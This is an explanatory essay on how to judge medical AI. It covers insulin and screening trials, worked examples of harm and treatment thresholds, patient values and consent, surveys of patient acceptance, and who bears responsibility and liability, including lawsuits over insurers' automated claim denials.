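The measured benefit of an AI system depends heavily on the care it is compared with, as the voice-based insulin trial that the JAMA authors cite shows. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) gave smart speakers to adults with type 2 diabetes. Half checked in daily, reported their blood sugar and received an updated dose, while the other half relied on their usual clinician. The first group reached their best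 dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for the second.

The trial was small, with 16 people in each group, and lasted eight weeks. By the end, 13 people using the software had their blood sugar under control, compared with four in usual care. Nobody had severe low blood sugar. The researchers did not measure long-term complications of diabetes, such as eye and kidney damage.

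The software's advantage was more frequent dose changes, not better judgement than the doctors'. It changed doses an average of 7.3 times per patient, compared with 1.6 under usual care. "People simply don't have that much access to care," Nayak told Stanford Medicine (2024). The software followed fixed rules from a published guideline, and each patient's clinician chose the starting dose, the target and the rules for changing the dose. A nurse who phoned each patient every few days and applied the same rules might have done as well, but most clinics don't have a nurse free to do this.

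The advantage disappeared when the alternative was an attentive expert. Consultant360 summarises a trial by Ying and colleagues in 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Senior endocrinologists adjusted insulin doses for one group, and an AI guided the doses for the other. Blood sugar control was similar in the two groups. This is an impressive result for the AI, which would be very useful in a hospital without endocrinologists, but a hospital that already has them has little reason to expect healthier patients from using it.

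The realistic alternative to an AI is sometimes simpler software. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes an AI that learned from each patient's earlier doses but controlled blood sugar no better than an ordinary dose calculator. Patients accepted 78.7% of the AI's suggested meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the calculator's, so their distrust may have reduced its benefit.

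### Count the patients whom nobody sees

Most comparisons between clinicians and AI leave out the patients who never reach a clinician. Suppose 1,000 people need care. Clinicians see 850 of them in time and make a harmful error with 2% of those patients. Of the 150 they don't see in time, 10% come to harm. The AI sees all 1,000 and makes a harmful error with 3%.

| Arrangement | Harm from errors | Harm from not being seen | Total |
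|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, 15% unseen | 17 | 15 | 32 |
| AI for everyone | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Clinicians, 5% unseen | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Clinicians for 850, AI for the other 150 | 21.5 | 0 | 21.5 |

The AI is 50% more likely than the clinicians to make a harmful error, but slightly fewer people come to harm with it because nobody goes without care. With these error rates, the same number of people would come to harm either way if one person in eight went unseen by the clinicians. If the clinicians could reduce that share to 5%, they would do better than the AI.

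The last row has a better outcome than any of the others. There, the AI handles only the patients whom clinicians would not have reached, so no patient gets a less accurate AI in place of a more accurate clinician. An advisory AI could also help by saving clinicians' time. If it let them see 900 people without changing their error rate, 28 people would be harmed, fewer than with the AI alone.

These results depend on the assumption that everybody uses the AI. If 5% of people cannot use it, perhaps because they have no phone or do not speak its language, about 33 come to harm and the clinicians again have better outcomes. The insulin trial accepted only English speakers and excluded people who faced technical barriers at home, so its results may not hold for the patients whom clinics find hardest to reach.

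The AI's error rate may also rise when patients have to describe their own symptoms. Wachter has cited an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when laypeople asked the questions than when it was given written cases. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were relaying someone else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of their life" could become just a bad one. Someone who actually had the headache would be unlikely to make that mistake. The objection is reasonable, but patients can still leave out facts they don't realise are important. The safest estimate of the error rate for this calculation comes from people like those the service would treat, using the AI as they would use it.

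Clinicians' figures should be examined just as carefully. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. A hospital that compares an AI's measured errors with those of an ideal doctor, or of its own best specialist, will reject systems that would have helped its patients.

### Whether savings reach patients

Advice from an LLM can be very cheap. In the Kenyan trial, the model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Agweyu and colleagues warn that these figures leave out other costs of owning and running the system. The clinics also still paid the officers, whose median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI. The savings may have covered the cost of the advice, but the advice did not free officers to see more patients.

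Doing without the clinician saves more, which is the argument in the title of Tradeoffs' interview with Wachter, *We can't afford all these humans* (2026). Saved time or money helps patients only if someone spends it on them. A screening service could use the 44% saved in MASAI to read images sooner, or employ fewer radiologists and leave waiting times unchanged. Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients* (2026) describes a debate that turned to payment incentives. In *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*, Owens and Bettelheim (2026) similarly ask whom medical AI tools are working for.

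Sandle (2026), in *AI and healthcare*, asks whether AI will create an "economy class" of medicine or make expertise available to more people. Both could happen. If Wachter is right that patients will keep valuing what physicians offer besides decisions, people who can see only an AI get a lesser service even when its decisions are accurate. They may still be healthier than they were with no service.

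The stronger form of the worry is that adopting the AI now could prevent better care later. In the invented example, a health service that gives everyone the AI reduces the number of people harmed from 32 to 30. If it then stops trying to hire clinicians, it loses the chance to reduce that number to 24. This is a serious objection in a rich city that could hire them within a year. It is much weaker where training enough doctors would take decades, because more patients would be harmed in the meantime without the AI.

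Doctors who treat poor patients raise a different objection in The Nation (2026). They argue that AI enthusiasts overlook what is damaging their patients' health, such as hospital closures, eviction and the loss of health insurance. Even when an AI chooses the right drug, the patient may not be able to afford it.

AI can also direct human attention to people who would otherwise wait. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes how Mirai, a free, open-source model, was used in a safety-net setting, which serves many disadvantaged patients. Women the model rated most likely to have cancer received faster follow-up. The AI changed who was seen first, while clinicians still made the diagnosis. The study included too few better-off women to test whether this narrowed the gap between them and disadvantaged women.

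### When errors fall on some groups more than others

An AI can reduce total harm while increasing it for the people who already have the worst care. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in the example belong to a minority that the AI's training data covered poorly. The AI makes harmful errors with 7% of the minority and 2% of everyone else, so the overall rate is still 3%. Clinicians fail to see 35% of the minority in time, but only 10% of the majority.

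| | Majority (800 people) | Minority (200 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with clinicians | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| Harm with the AI | 16 | 14 | 30 |

Outcomes are better overall with the AI, but worse for the minority, even though these patients are finally being seen. A clinic that looked only at overall outcomes would miss this. The clinic might do better to use the AI for the majority and have clinicians spend the time this frees on the minority. But that would mean giving people different care according to their group, which many patients and courts would find hard to accept.

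There is little evidence on whether the effects of AI differ between patient groups. MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether its results held equally across those groups. The Kenyan trial found no sign that the effect varied with patients' age or sex, but with fewer than 200 treatment failures, it could have missed a difference. The most reassuring result comes from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested Google's AI on 115,973 British mammograms and found no systematic differences between demographic groups.

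That result came from stored images. When the same AI ran at 12 working sites, without affecting care, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold for flagging a mammogram. If the threshold were wrong, radiologists would still have a chance to correct an advisory AI's mistakes, but an autonomous AI would keep clearing or recalling the wrong women until someone noticed the pattern.

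## Keep the patient's values and consent in the decision

Whether patients do better with an AI depends on what counts as better, and patients disagree about that. A dressmaker with breast cancer may care more about keeping the use of her fingers than about somewhat lowering the risk of the cancer returning. She can learn from outcome data how likely each result is, but not how bad it would be for her.

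### Fact and value in the same recommendation

An AI may well answer factual questions more accurately than a doctor, such as how likely a disease is and how often a treatment works or does harm. But which harm is worse is a question of value, and the patient usually knows more about that than the AI or the doctor.

Suppose that after the milder treatment the cancer would return in 10 of every 100 women like the dressmaker. Chemotherapy would prevent three of those recurrences but leave five women with permanently numb fingers. A retired teacher might think numb fingers a tenth as bad as a recurrence. For her, five cases of numbness are as bad as half a recurrence, so preventing three recurrences makes chemotherapy worthwhile. The dressmaker would lose her livelihood and thinks numb fingers as bad as a recurrence, so for her chemotherapy does more harm than good. Both women can accept these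 numbers and still be right to choose differently, because whether "You should have chemotherapy" is good advice depends on the patient's values as well as the medical facts.

### How likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile

In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer published a method for calculating this probability, which is called the treatment threshold. Suppose the woman with the swollen calf arrives in the evening and cannot have a scan until morning. The clinician must decide whether to start an anticoagulant before then.

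Let p be the probability that she has a clot, B the benefit of treating her if she has one, and H the harm of treating her if she does not. Treatment does more good than harm on average if

pB > (1 − p)H

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(H + B) > H, so the clinician should treat if

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose two women each have a 15% probability of a clot and the same medical risks. The first considers the benefit of needed treatment nine times as great as the harm of needless treatment. The second nursed her father after his brain bleed and gives bleeding three times more weight than the first does, so her ratio of harm to benefit is 1:3 instead of 1:9.

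| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Harm : benefit | 1:9 | 1:3 |
| Treatment threshold | 10% | 25% |
| Expected benefit at 15% | 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 |
| Expected harm at 15% | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 |
| Better choice | Treat tonight | Wait for the scan |

An AI that recommends treatment whenever the probability exceeds 10% gives the second woman the wrong advice even if its estimate of 15% is perfect, because the error is in the cut-off. If the AI is advisory and displays the probability, the clinician can ask her how she feels about bleeding. If it displays only "treat", neither of them can see that whoever set the cut-off has already answered that question for her. An autonomous AI would send the prescription without anyone asking her.

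*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to patients whose diagnosis is certain and who want to prevent a future event. The threshold is the risk of harm from treatment, multiplied by the weight the patient gives that harm, divided by the share of events the treatment prevents. In the cancer example, chemotherapy is worthwhile for the teacher if her risk of recurrence exceeds about 1.7% (0.1 × 5% ÷ 30%), and for the dressmaker only if it exceeds about 17%.

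Published cut-offs rarely show this reasoning. Many guidelines class a five-year risk of another clot as high if it is above 30% and low if it is 3% or less, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear how those figures were calculated.

Patients also disagree about which errors they want an AI to avoid. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of those who answered the question, 47% preferred an AI that misses almost nothing but often gives false alarms, and 36% one that rarely gives false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis. The rest wanted a balance. Any single setting would therefore go against the wishes of about half the patients or more.

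### When software ranks the treatments

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, sees both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, describe how Watson read a patient's record and sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. IBM sold its Watson health business in 2022, but the argument applies to any AI that ranks treatments:

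1. The best treatment for a patient depends on her values as well as her clinical details.
2. Watson's ranking pursues one goal that the patient did not choose. The dressmaker's fear of numb fingers has no effect on the order.
3. Respect for her autonomy requires her values to shape the ranking from the start. If she can only react to a finished list, they become secondary.
4. The ranking does not show that it depends on a value judgement, so doctor and patient may take the top treatment for the correct answer.
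5. Such systems therefore risk a return to paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's old role.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is the most open to dispute, because an oncologist could ask the dressmaker about her goals before reading the ranking, then explain why the top treatment doesn't suit her. The ranking would then do little harm. But a busy oncologist is likely to start from the list, and clinicians often accept an AI's output.

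Ezio Di Nucci objects that McDougall confuses advice with decisions. In DataEthics' *Bioethics professor it is about finding the middle ground*, Di Nucci agreed that Watson should give purely medical advice, without the patient's values. That would work for an AI that only listed the likely results of each treatment, but an AI that ranks treatments needs a goal to rank them by. Di Nucci and colleagues themselves say that choosing disease-free survival makes a contested goal the default, and warn that a company may prefer a goal because it is easy to measure.

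Doctors impose their values too. An oncologist who puts survival first will recommend chemotherapy to the dressmaker, and McDougall accepts that consultations often fall short of shared decision-making. But oncologists differ, so a second opinion can reveal that there was a choice, whereas an AI weighs survival against other goals the same way at every hospital that uses it. Specialists at one New York cancer centre trained Watson. Researchers in Thailand found that its advice differed from that of local oncologists in 17% of cases, partly because the oncologists preferred non-US guidelines.

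McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would ask for each patient's values and rank the treatments accordingly. Software could do the dressmaker's calculation instantly once it had the weight she gives each outcome, but getting those weights is harder. Few people have compared numb fingers with a recurrence of cancer, and their answers may change with the wording of the question or after they talk to someone who lives with the numbness. An AI that treated her first answer as final would base a precise ranking of treatments on a guess.

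Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest testing such systems with a method from research on decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help patients compare treatments. Researchers would measure value-congruence, meaning how well patients' choices match what they say matters to them. If patients' choices matched their values better after a consultation with AI than after an ordinary one, the fact that doctors also impose values would count in the AI's favour.

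An autonomous AI has to correctly identify the patient's values on its own or keep to decisions where patients' values hardly vary. Even when it only renews a prescription for blood pressure tablets, it needs to ask about side effects, because the patient may now mind them more than she did at first.

### What to tell patients about the AI

Informed consent requires a patient to know whatever could reasonably change her choice. Doctors don't ask permission to consult a textbook, and few patients would want to hear about software that sharpens an X-ray, but an AI's involvement in the decision itself seems to matter more. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Chen and Cui in which 1,762 US adults read about a physician. Their trust and intention to seek care were highest when the physician was described as not using AI,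 and lowest when the physician was described as using it extensively.

This is a good reason to tell patients, but someone who learns only that a clinic uses AI may avoid care that would have helped her. Telling her how well the AI performs should reduce that risk. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. High accuracy, regulatory approval, checks by a clinician and evidence of improvement on usual care each made patients 13–18% more likely to accept the device. Details about data privacy and the handling of malfunctions had less influence.

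When AI has advised on a decision, the clinician should at least tell the patient, explain which goal the advice serves, and give their own reasons for following or rejecting it. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that "It's what Watson recommends" is a worse answer than "It's what I recommend", since the patient can question the doctor. When AI makes the decision, the patient needs to know beforehand that no clinician will consider her case first, how the AI's errors compare with those of the care she would otherwise get, and how to reach a person.

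What the patient is told should depend on how people actually use the product, not on its label. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) argues that if no clinician could assess the advice in the time available, the advice in effect replaces the clinician's decision. Telling the patient that "your doctor used AI to help" would then mislead her about who had thought about her case.

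Patients differ on whether they also want a say in using AI in their care. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 patients said this was important. One wanted a say even if the machine was "100% accurate". Others would leave the choice to their doctors, as long as someone told them about it.

### A human decision, or a second human look

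A patient who claims a right to a human decision-maker is asking for more than one who claims a right to information, because a human decision takes up clinicians' time. In favour of the claim, she can give a person her reasons, expect a reply and hold that person to it. However, other patients may wait longer, and she may get a less accurate decision. She can accept a less accurate decision for herself, but she cannot accept a longer wait on other patients' behalf.

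Giving patients a right to ask for a check takes much less time than checking every decision. If a check takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 AI decisions takes about 167 hours, but if only 5% of patients ask for one, it takes about eight. These checks may also catch a larger share of errors than routine sign-off, because a patient who objects often supplies a fact the AI did not have. *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* describes UK research in which patients wanted a choice about whether AI was used and a way to contest its decisions. Most expected doctors to keep the final say over their care.

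The weakness of this arrangement is that it relies on patients to object. Confident, fluent and well-informed people will do so more often than people who are frightened or very ill. It also does not help patients who cannot notice the mistake, such as a woman who receives a false all-clear after a mammogram and has no reason to contest it.

### What patients accept

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) reported that people were less willing to use automated care and would pay less for it. In one experiment, 40% of participants signed up for a free stress assessment by a human, but only 26% did when it was by a computer, although the stated accuracy was the same. They traced the reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is different about one's own case. NYU Stern reports that the reluctance disappeared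 when a physician added input to the automated care.

Critics reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the AI when they knew it was more accurate. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal. Either way, accuracy can outweigh the reluctance, and the later studies give some idea of how much accuracy that takes.

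Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. Each visit had a random mix of features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the probability of choosing a visit.

| Feature of the visit | Change in percentage points |
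|---|---|
| Clinician present, compared with none | +18.4 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, compared with worse | +19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist, compared with worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist, compared with worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI approved by the FDA, compared with not approved | +11.1 |

Accuracy appears to matter most partly because the comparison starts from a bad AI. Improving accuracy from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's adds about 13 points, less than a clinician's presence adds. These figures are averages over many combinations of features, so they don't show how people would choose between two particular visits.

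Most patients in Busch and colleagues' international survey wanted a physician to have the last word if physicians and AI were equally accurate.

| Who should make the diagnosis | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
| Both, with physicians deciding | 72.9% |
| Both, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Both, with the AI deciding | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

The hospitals recruited whoever was available, mostly in radiology departments, and the researchers piloted the questions in January 2023, when few patients had used an LLM. A German study, *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025), drew its participants at random from the general population and found less concern about autonomy. Its 3,030 participants received descriptions of hospital AI that varied in reliability, transparency, cost and autonomy. Reliability explained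 up to 10.5% of the variation in their answers and autonomy at most 1.3%, although people preferred AI that worked with doctors.

Kühne and colleagues also describe a Danish study of about 1,000 adults in which the most important feature of a hospital's AI was that physicians remained ultimately responsible. The two results are compatible if people care less about whether an AI acts alone than about whether someone is accountable for what it does.

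The way a doctor uses advice also affects trust. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine eye consultations. On a seven-point scale, they trusted the decisions less when the AI suggested a diagnosis (5.00) than when it only highlighted features of the image (5.37). Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly. In a second experiment with 570 people, the gap in trust appeared only when the doctor looked at the AI's output and the images together, not when the doctor judged the images first. This creates a trade-off for clinics, because clinicians in the trials of diagnosis tended to score slightly higher when they saw the AI's answer at the start.

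Some patients prefer AI. It may be available tonight when the wait for a clinician is three months, and some people find it easier to describe an embarrassing symptom to a machine. Bracic and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to prefer an AI's diagnosis if they thought clinicians would ignore what was unique about them, the reverse of the usual concern that AI will do so (uniqueness neglect). If respect for patients' values supports their claim to a human decision, it also supports letting well-informed adults decline one, at least where the AI has proved safe.

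The difficulty is making sure the patient's choice is "well-informed". DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes a study in which 300 people read medical advice without knowing its source. They rated the AI's answers as more trustworthy than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong. A patient's trust in an AI's answers is therefore poor evidence that the answers are good, and a clinic that offers the choice has to give patients the error rates.

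Almost all of these studies asked about hypothetical care, and people with a real illness may be more cautious. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, a 2026 survey of about 110 men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer, none said they would fully accept an AI's recommendation to start treatment. Most said they would consider it and then consult a clinician or do their own research.

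### Whether an accurate but opaque AI is good enough

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can fully explain how they turn a patient's data into an answer. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known defence of using them anyway. He noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong. London concluded that careful tests of accuracy justify relying on a system, and that insisting on an explainable one could harm patients if it is less accurate.

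Janhonen and colleagues describe how doctors once believed that enlarged thymus glands were suffocating babies, and irradiated the glands. Their explanation was easy to follow, but they had based their idea of a normal gland on the bodies of poor infants whose glands had shrunk through illness and hunger. The radiation greatly raised the patients' risk of thyroid and breast cancer.

London's defence works best when testers can check the AI's answers. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that testers can often check a diagnosis, but have no comparable standard for the best cancer treatment. Without one, doctors need to see the AI's reasons to judge its advice. A test of predicted survival also wouldn't reveal that an AI gave the dressmaker's hands no weight.

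Some opacity is also avoidable, such as when a company keeps its methods secret to protect its profits. London's comparison with aspirin does not justify this secrecy.

An accurate probability can be more useful than an explanation. Gitau argues that explanations cannot make up for inaccurate confidence estimates. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and testers can check this without knowing how the model works. For the woman with the swollen calf, a trustworthy 15% estimate of her chance of a clot would help more than a fluent explanation of the AI's result, because she and her clinician could compare the estimate with her own threshold.

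Surveys seem to disagree on whether patients prefer explanation or accuracy. In Busch and colleagues' survey, 70% chose an accurate AI whose decisions they could follow over a more accurate one whose decisions they could not. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that 86–92% of participants in UK citizens' juries preferred accuracy to explanation in healthcare. How the question was asked may explain much of the gap. Busch and colleagues did not say how much less accurate the explainable AI would be, whereas a citizens' jury hears evidence and discusses it before voting. The jurors were not indifferent to explanations in general, since they preferred them in criminal justice.

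A patient deciding about treatment needs to know the likely results of each option, how uncertain they are, and the goal used to rank the options. Even an opaque AI model can come with this information if its developers test it properly and state the goal. The patient doesn't need an account of the model's internal calculations, just as she doesn't need one of her doctor's brain. If the AI is advisory, the clinician can supply any missing information, but an autonomous AI has to give her all of it directly, before its decision takes effect.

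## Settle who answers for the decision and what the law requires

The Danes who wanted physicians to remain "ultimately responsible" for a hospital's AI could have meant several kinds of responsibility. Moral responsibility means that others can fairly blame a person for what happened. Legal liability means having to pay compensation or face a penalty, which the law sometimes imposes on people who did nothing wrong. A duty to explain and repair means having to tell the patient what went wrong, treat the injury and keep it from happening to someone else.

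Liability, blame and the duty to explain an injury often fall on different people. A hospital's insurer may pay for an injury that nobody deserves blame for, and the patient won't learn from the payment why she was hurt.

### One wrong prescription under three arrangements

Suppose an AI chooses a full dose of an anticoagulant for the woman with the swollen calf. Her kidneys are failing, as a blood test showed a week earlier, so the drug builds up in her body and she has a serious bleed. The AI never had the test result because the hospital had not connected the system to the laboratory's records and the developer had not programmed it to request the result.

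In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that a clinician's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the injury. A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as setting up equipment carelessly. A claim against the AI's developer would usually be for product liability, alleging that the design or the warnings were defective.

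| | Clinician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises and the clinician decides | Easiest to hold liable, since a competent doctor checks the kidneys first | Liable for its employee, and perhaps for the missing laboratory link | Can say that a doctor made the decision |
| Clinician signs fifty AI-drafted prescriptions in ten minutes | Still answers for the signature | Easier to blame, because it set the pace | Can say that a doctor approved the dose |
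| AI prescribes alone | Did not consider the case | Chose the AI, connected it and had to monitor it | Easiest to hold liable, since nobody stood between its product and the patient |

The clinician's legal position is almost the same in the first two rows, even though the clinician in the second row has no time to check the kidneys. In the third row, a clinician may still be exposed to liability, like the physician named on a Utah renewal.

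The table shows how lawyers would probably argue rather than how courts have ruled. James Hennessy, a health lawyer quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive, says there is not yet enough case law to know who would be liable when an AI agent's recommendation harms a patient. Hennessy adds that physicians still answer to state licensing boards regardless.

Clinicians also face a legal risk if they overrule an AI that turns out to be right. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to go along with the AI, which makes human review less independent.

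### The responsibility gap

In the prescription case, several people could have prevented the harm. The philosopher Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody could have. The argument goes like this:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
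2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what to expect, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for anything else. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
3. A machine that learns during use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict.
4. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a gap.

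One of Matthias's examples is software that learned to recognise lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy person it diagnoses with cancer is harmed, even though the designers made a sensible choice.

An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias objects that the software was meant for places without an expert. Matthias also argues that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. This goes too far, since AI saved Sweden's breast-screening radiologists time even though a radiologist still read every image. But the first objection holds for patients whom no clinician would otherwise see, and they may gain the most from autonomous AI.

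The third premise is weaker in medicine than it looks. Developers normally freeze a diagnostic model before release, so it does not keep learning from patients. Nobody can predict every answer an LLM will give, but a developer can be blamed without that much foresight. If tests show that a model recommends a dangerous dose in one case per thousand, its developer knows someone will be hurt, though not who. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a product without adequate warning of its dangers.

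Many apparent gaps in responsibility are therefore ordinary carelessness shared among several people, as with the missing kidney test. A real gap remains when everyone has tested, warned and monitored properly and a patient is still hurt. It could widen if hospitals adopt AI agents that revise their own methods. Hennessy worries that an agent the FDA approves in January might work quite differently by July.

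One reply is that somebody can accept responsibility beforehand. In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a sufficiently senior person agree to answer for what a military robot does before anyone uses it. In medicine, a developer or a hospital could make the same commitment. Since 2019, the AMA's policy has been that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. Doctronic has said it bought malpractice insurance covering its AI.

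Volunteering for blame does not make a person blameworthy, because a chief executive who promises to accept blame gains no control over individual doses. This is a good objection if the aim is to find someone who morally deserves blame for each dose. It is a much weaker objection to making an institution pay, explain and repair, because none of these depends on having controlled that dose. The executive can also deserve blame for a decision they did control, such as launching the AI after poor tests.

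So the gap is mainly one of blame, and medicine already involves harm that is nobody's fault, such as a rare reaction to a properly prescribed drug. Matthias notes that societies spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. New Zealand compensates people for injuries caused by medical treatment without requiring them to prove fault. A similar scheme for AI would help injured patients, but it would need to charge careless developers more, or they would have little reason to improve.

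### The supervisor who takes the blame

If an institution does not settle responsibility in advance, it may fall to whoever was closest to the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people blame human operators for failures they had limited control over. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

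Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

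Elish argues that the operators received blame out of proportion to their control, not that they made no mistakes. The same can be said of the safety driver in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been streaming a television show, but Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

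A doctor who has 12 seconds to approve each prescription is in a similar position. Whether the blame is fair depends on what the doctor could have done with the time, information and authority the hospital provided. A doctor who had ten minutes and could open the kidney result with one click was negligent to skip it, but if the result was in a system the doctor could not open, the signature only identified someone for the patient to sue.

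Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and how people described them, so it does not show how often this happens. The effect may be weaker in medicine than in aviation or nuclear power because injured patients have a financial reason to sue the hospital as well. But the consequences can still be worse for a doctor, whose career a licensing board can end, than for a hospital that settles a lawsuit.

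### Doctors' signatures on insurers' refusals

American health insurers offer the clearest example of doctors who formally have control but may exercise little judgement. Insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but their contracts and many laws require a clinician to make that decision.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, the denials would have taken 50,000 hours.

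The system behind this, PxDx, checks whether Cigna's policy covers the billed procedure for the listed diagnosis. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by both sides in a lawsuit, patients accuse Cigna of letting doctors rubber-stamp denials in batches. Cigna replies that PxDx speeds up approvals and sends mismatched claims to medical directors, who look at the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before signing. It disputes the 1.2-second figure. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but even a simple rule can displace a doctor's judgement.

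Cigna has a point when its policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis. Ten minutes with the patient's file may not change the answer, because the people who wrote the policy have already made the judgement. But then the doctor's signature adds almost nothing, and the patients say Cigna had promised them a physician's decision. Without the file, a doctor will also find it hard to notice a wrong or incomplete diagnosis code. Cigna says its doctors can overturn a denial on appeal if they receive the missing information, but that leaves the patient to find the error.

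In March 2025, the judge dismissed the patients' claim for benefits, finding nothing in their plans that guaranteed coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. The judge allowed claims that Cigna breached its duties to members and violated California's unfair competition law to continue. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named patients remained in the case in August. The two sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond. The court had not yet ruled on whether the doctors' review was adequate.

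The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns care that was still going on, whereas PxDx dealt with bills for care that patients had already received. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict, which compares each patient with about six million others in a database to estimate how long they will need to stay in a nursing facility. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

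The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Accounts of this case often misreport the 90% as the AI's error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, there would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Potter, a critic of the industry, reports that private Medicare plans as a whole lost more than 80% of appeals in 2023, so a high reversal rate is not unique to nH Predict. Such a high rate does suggest that many people who never appealed would have won.

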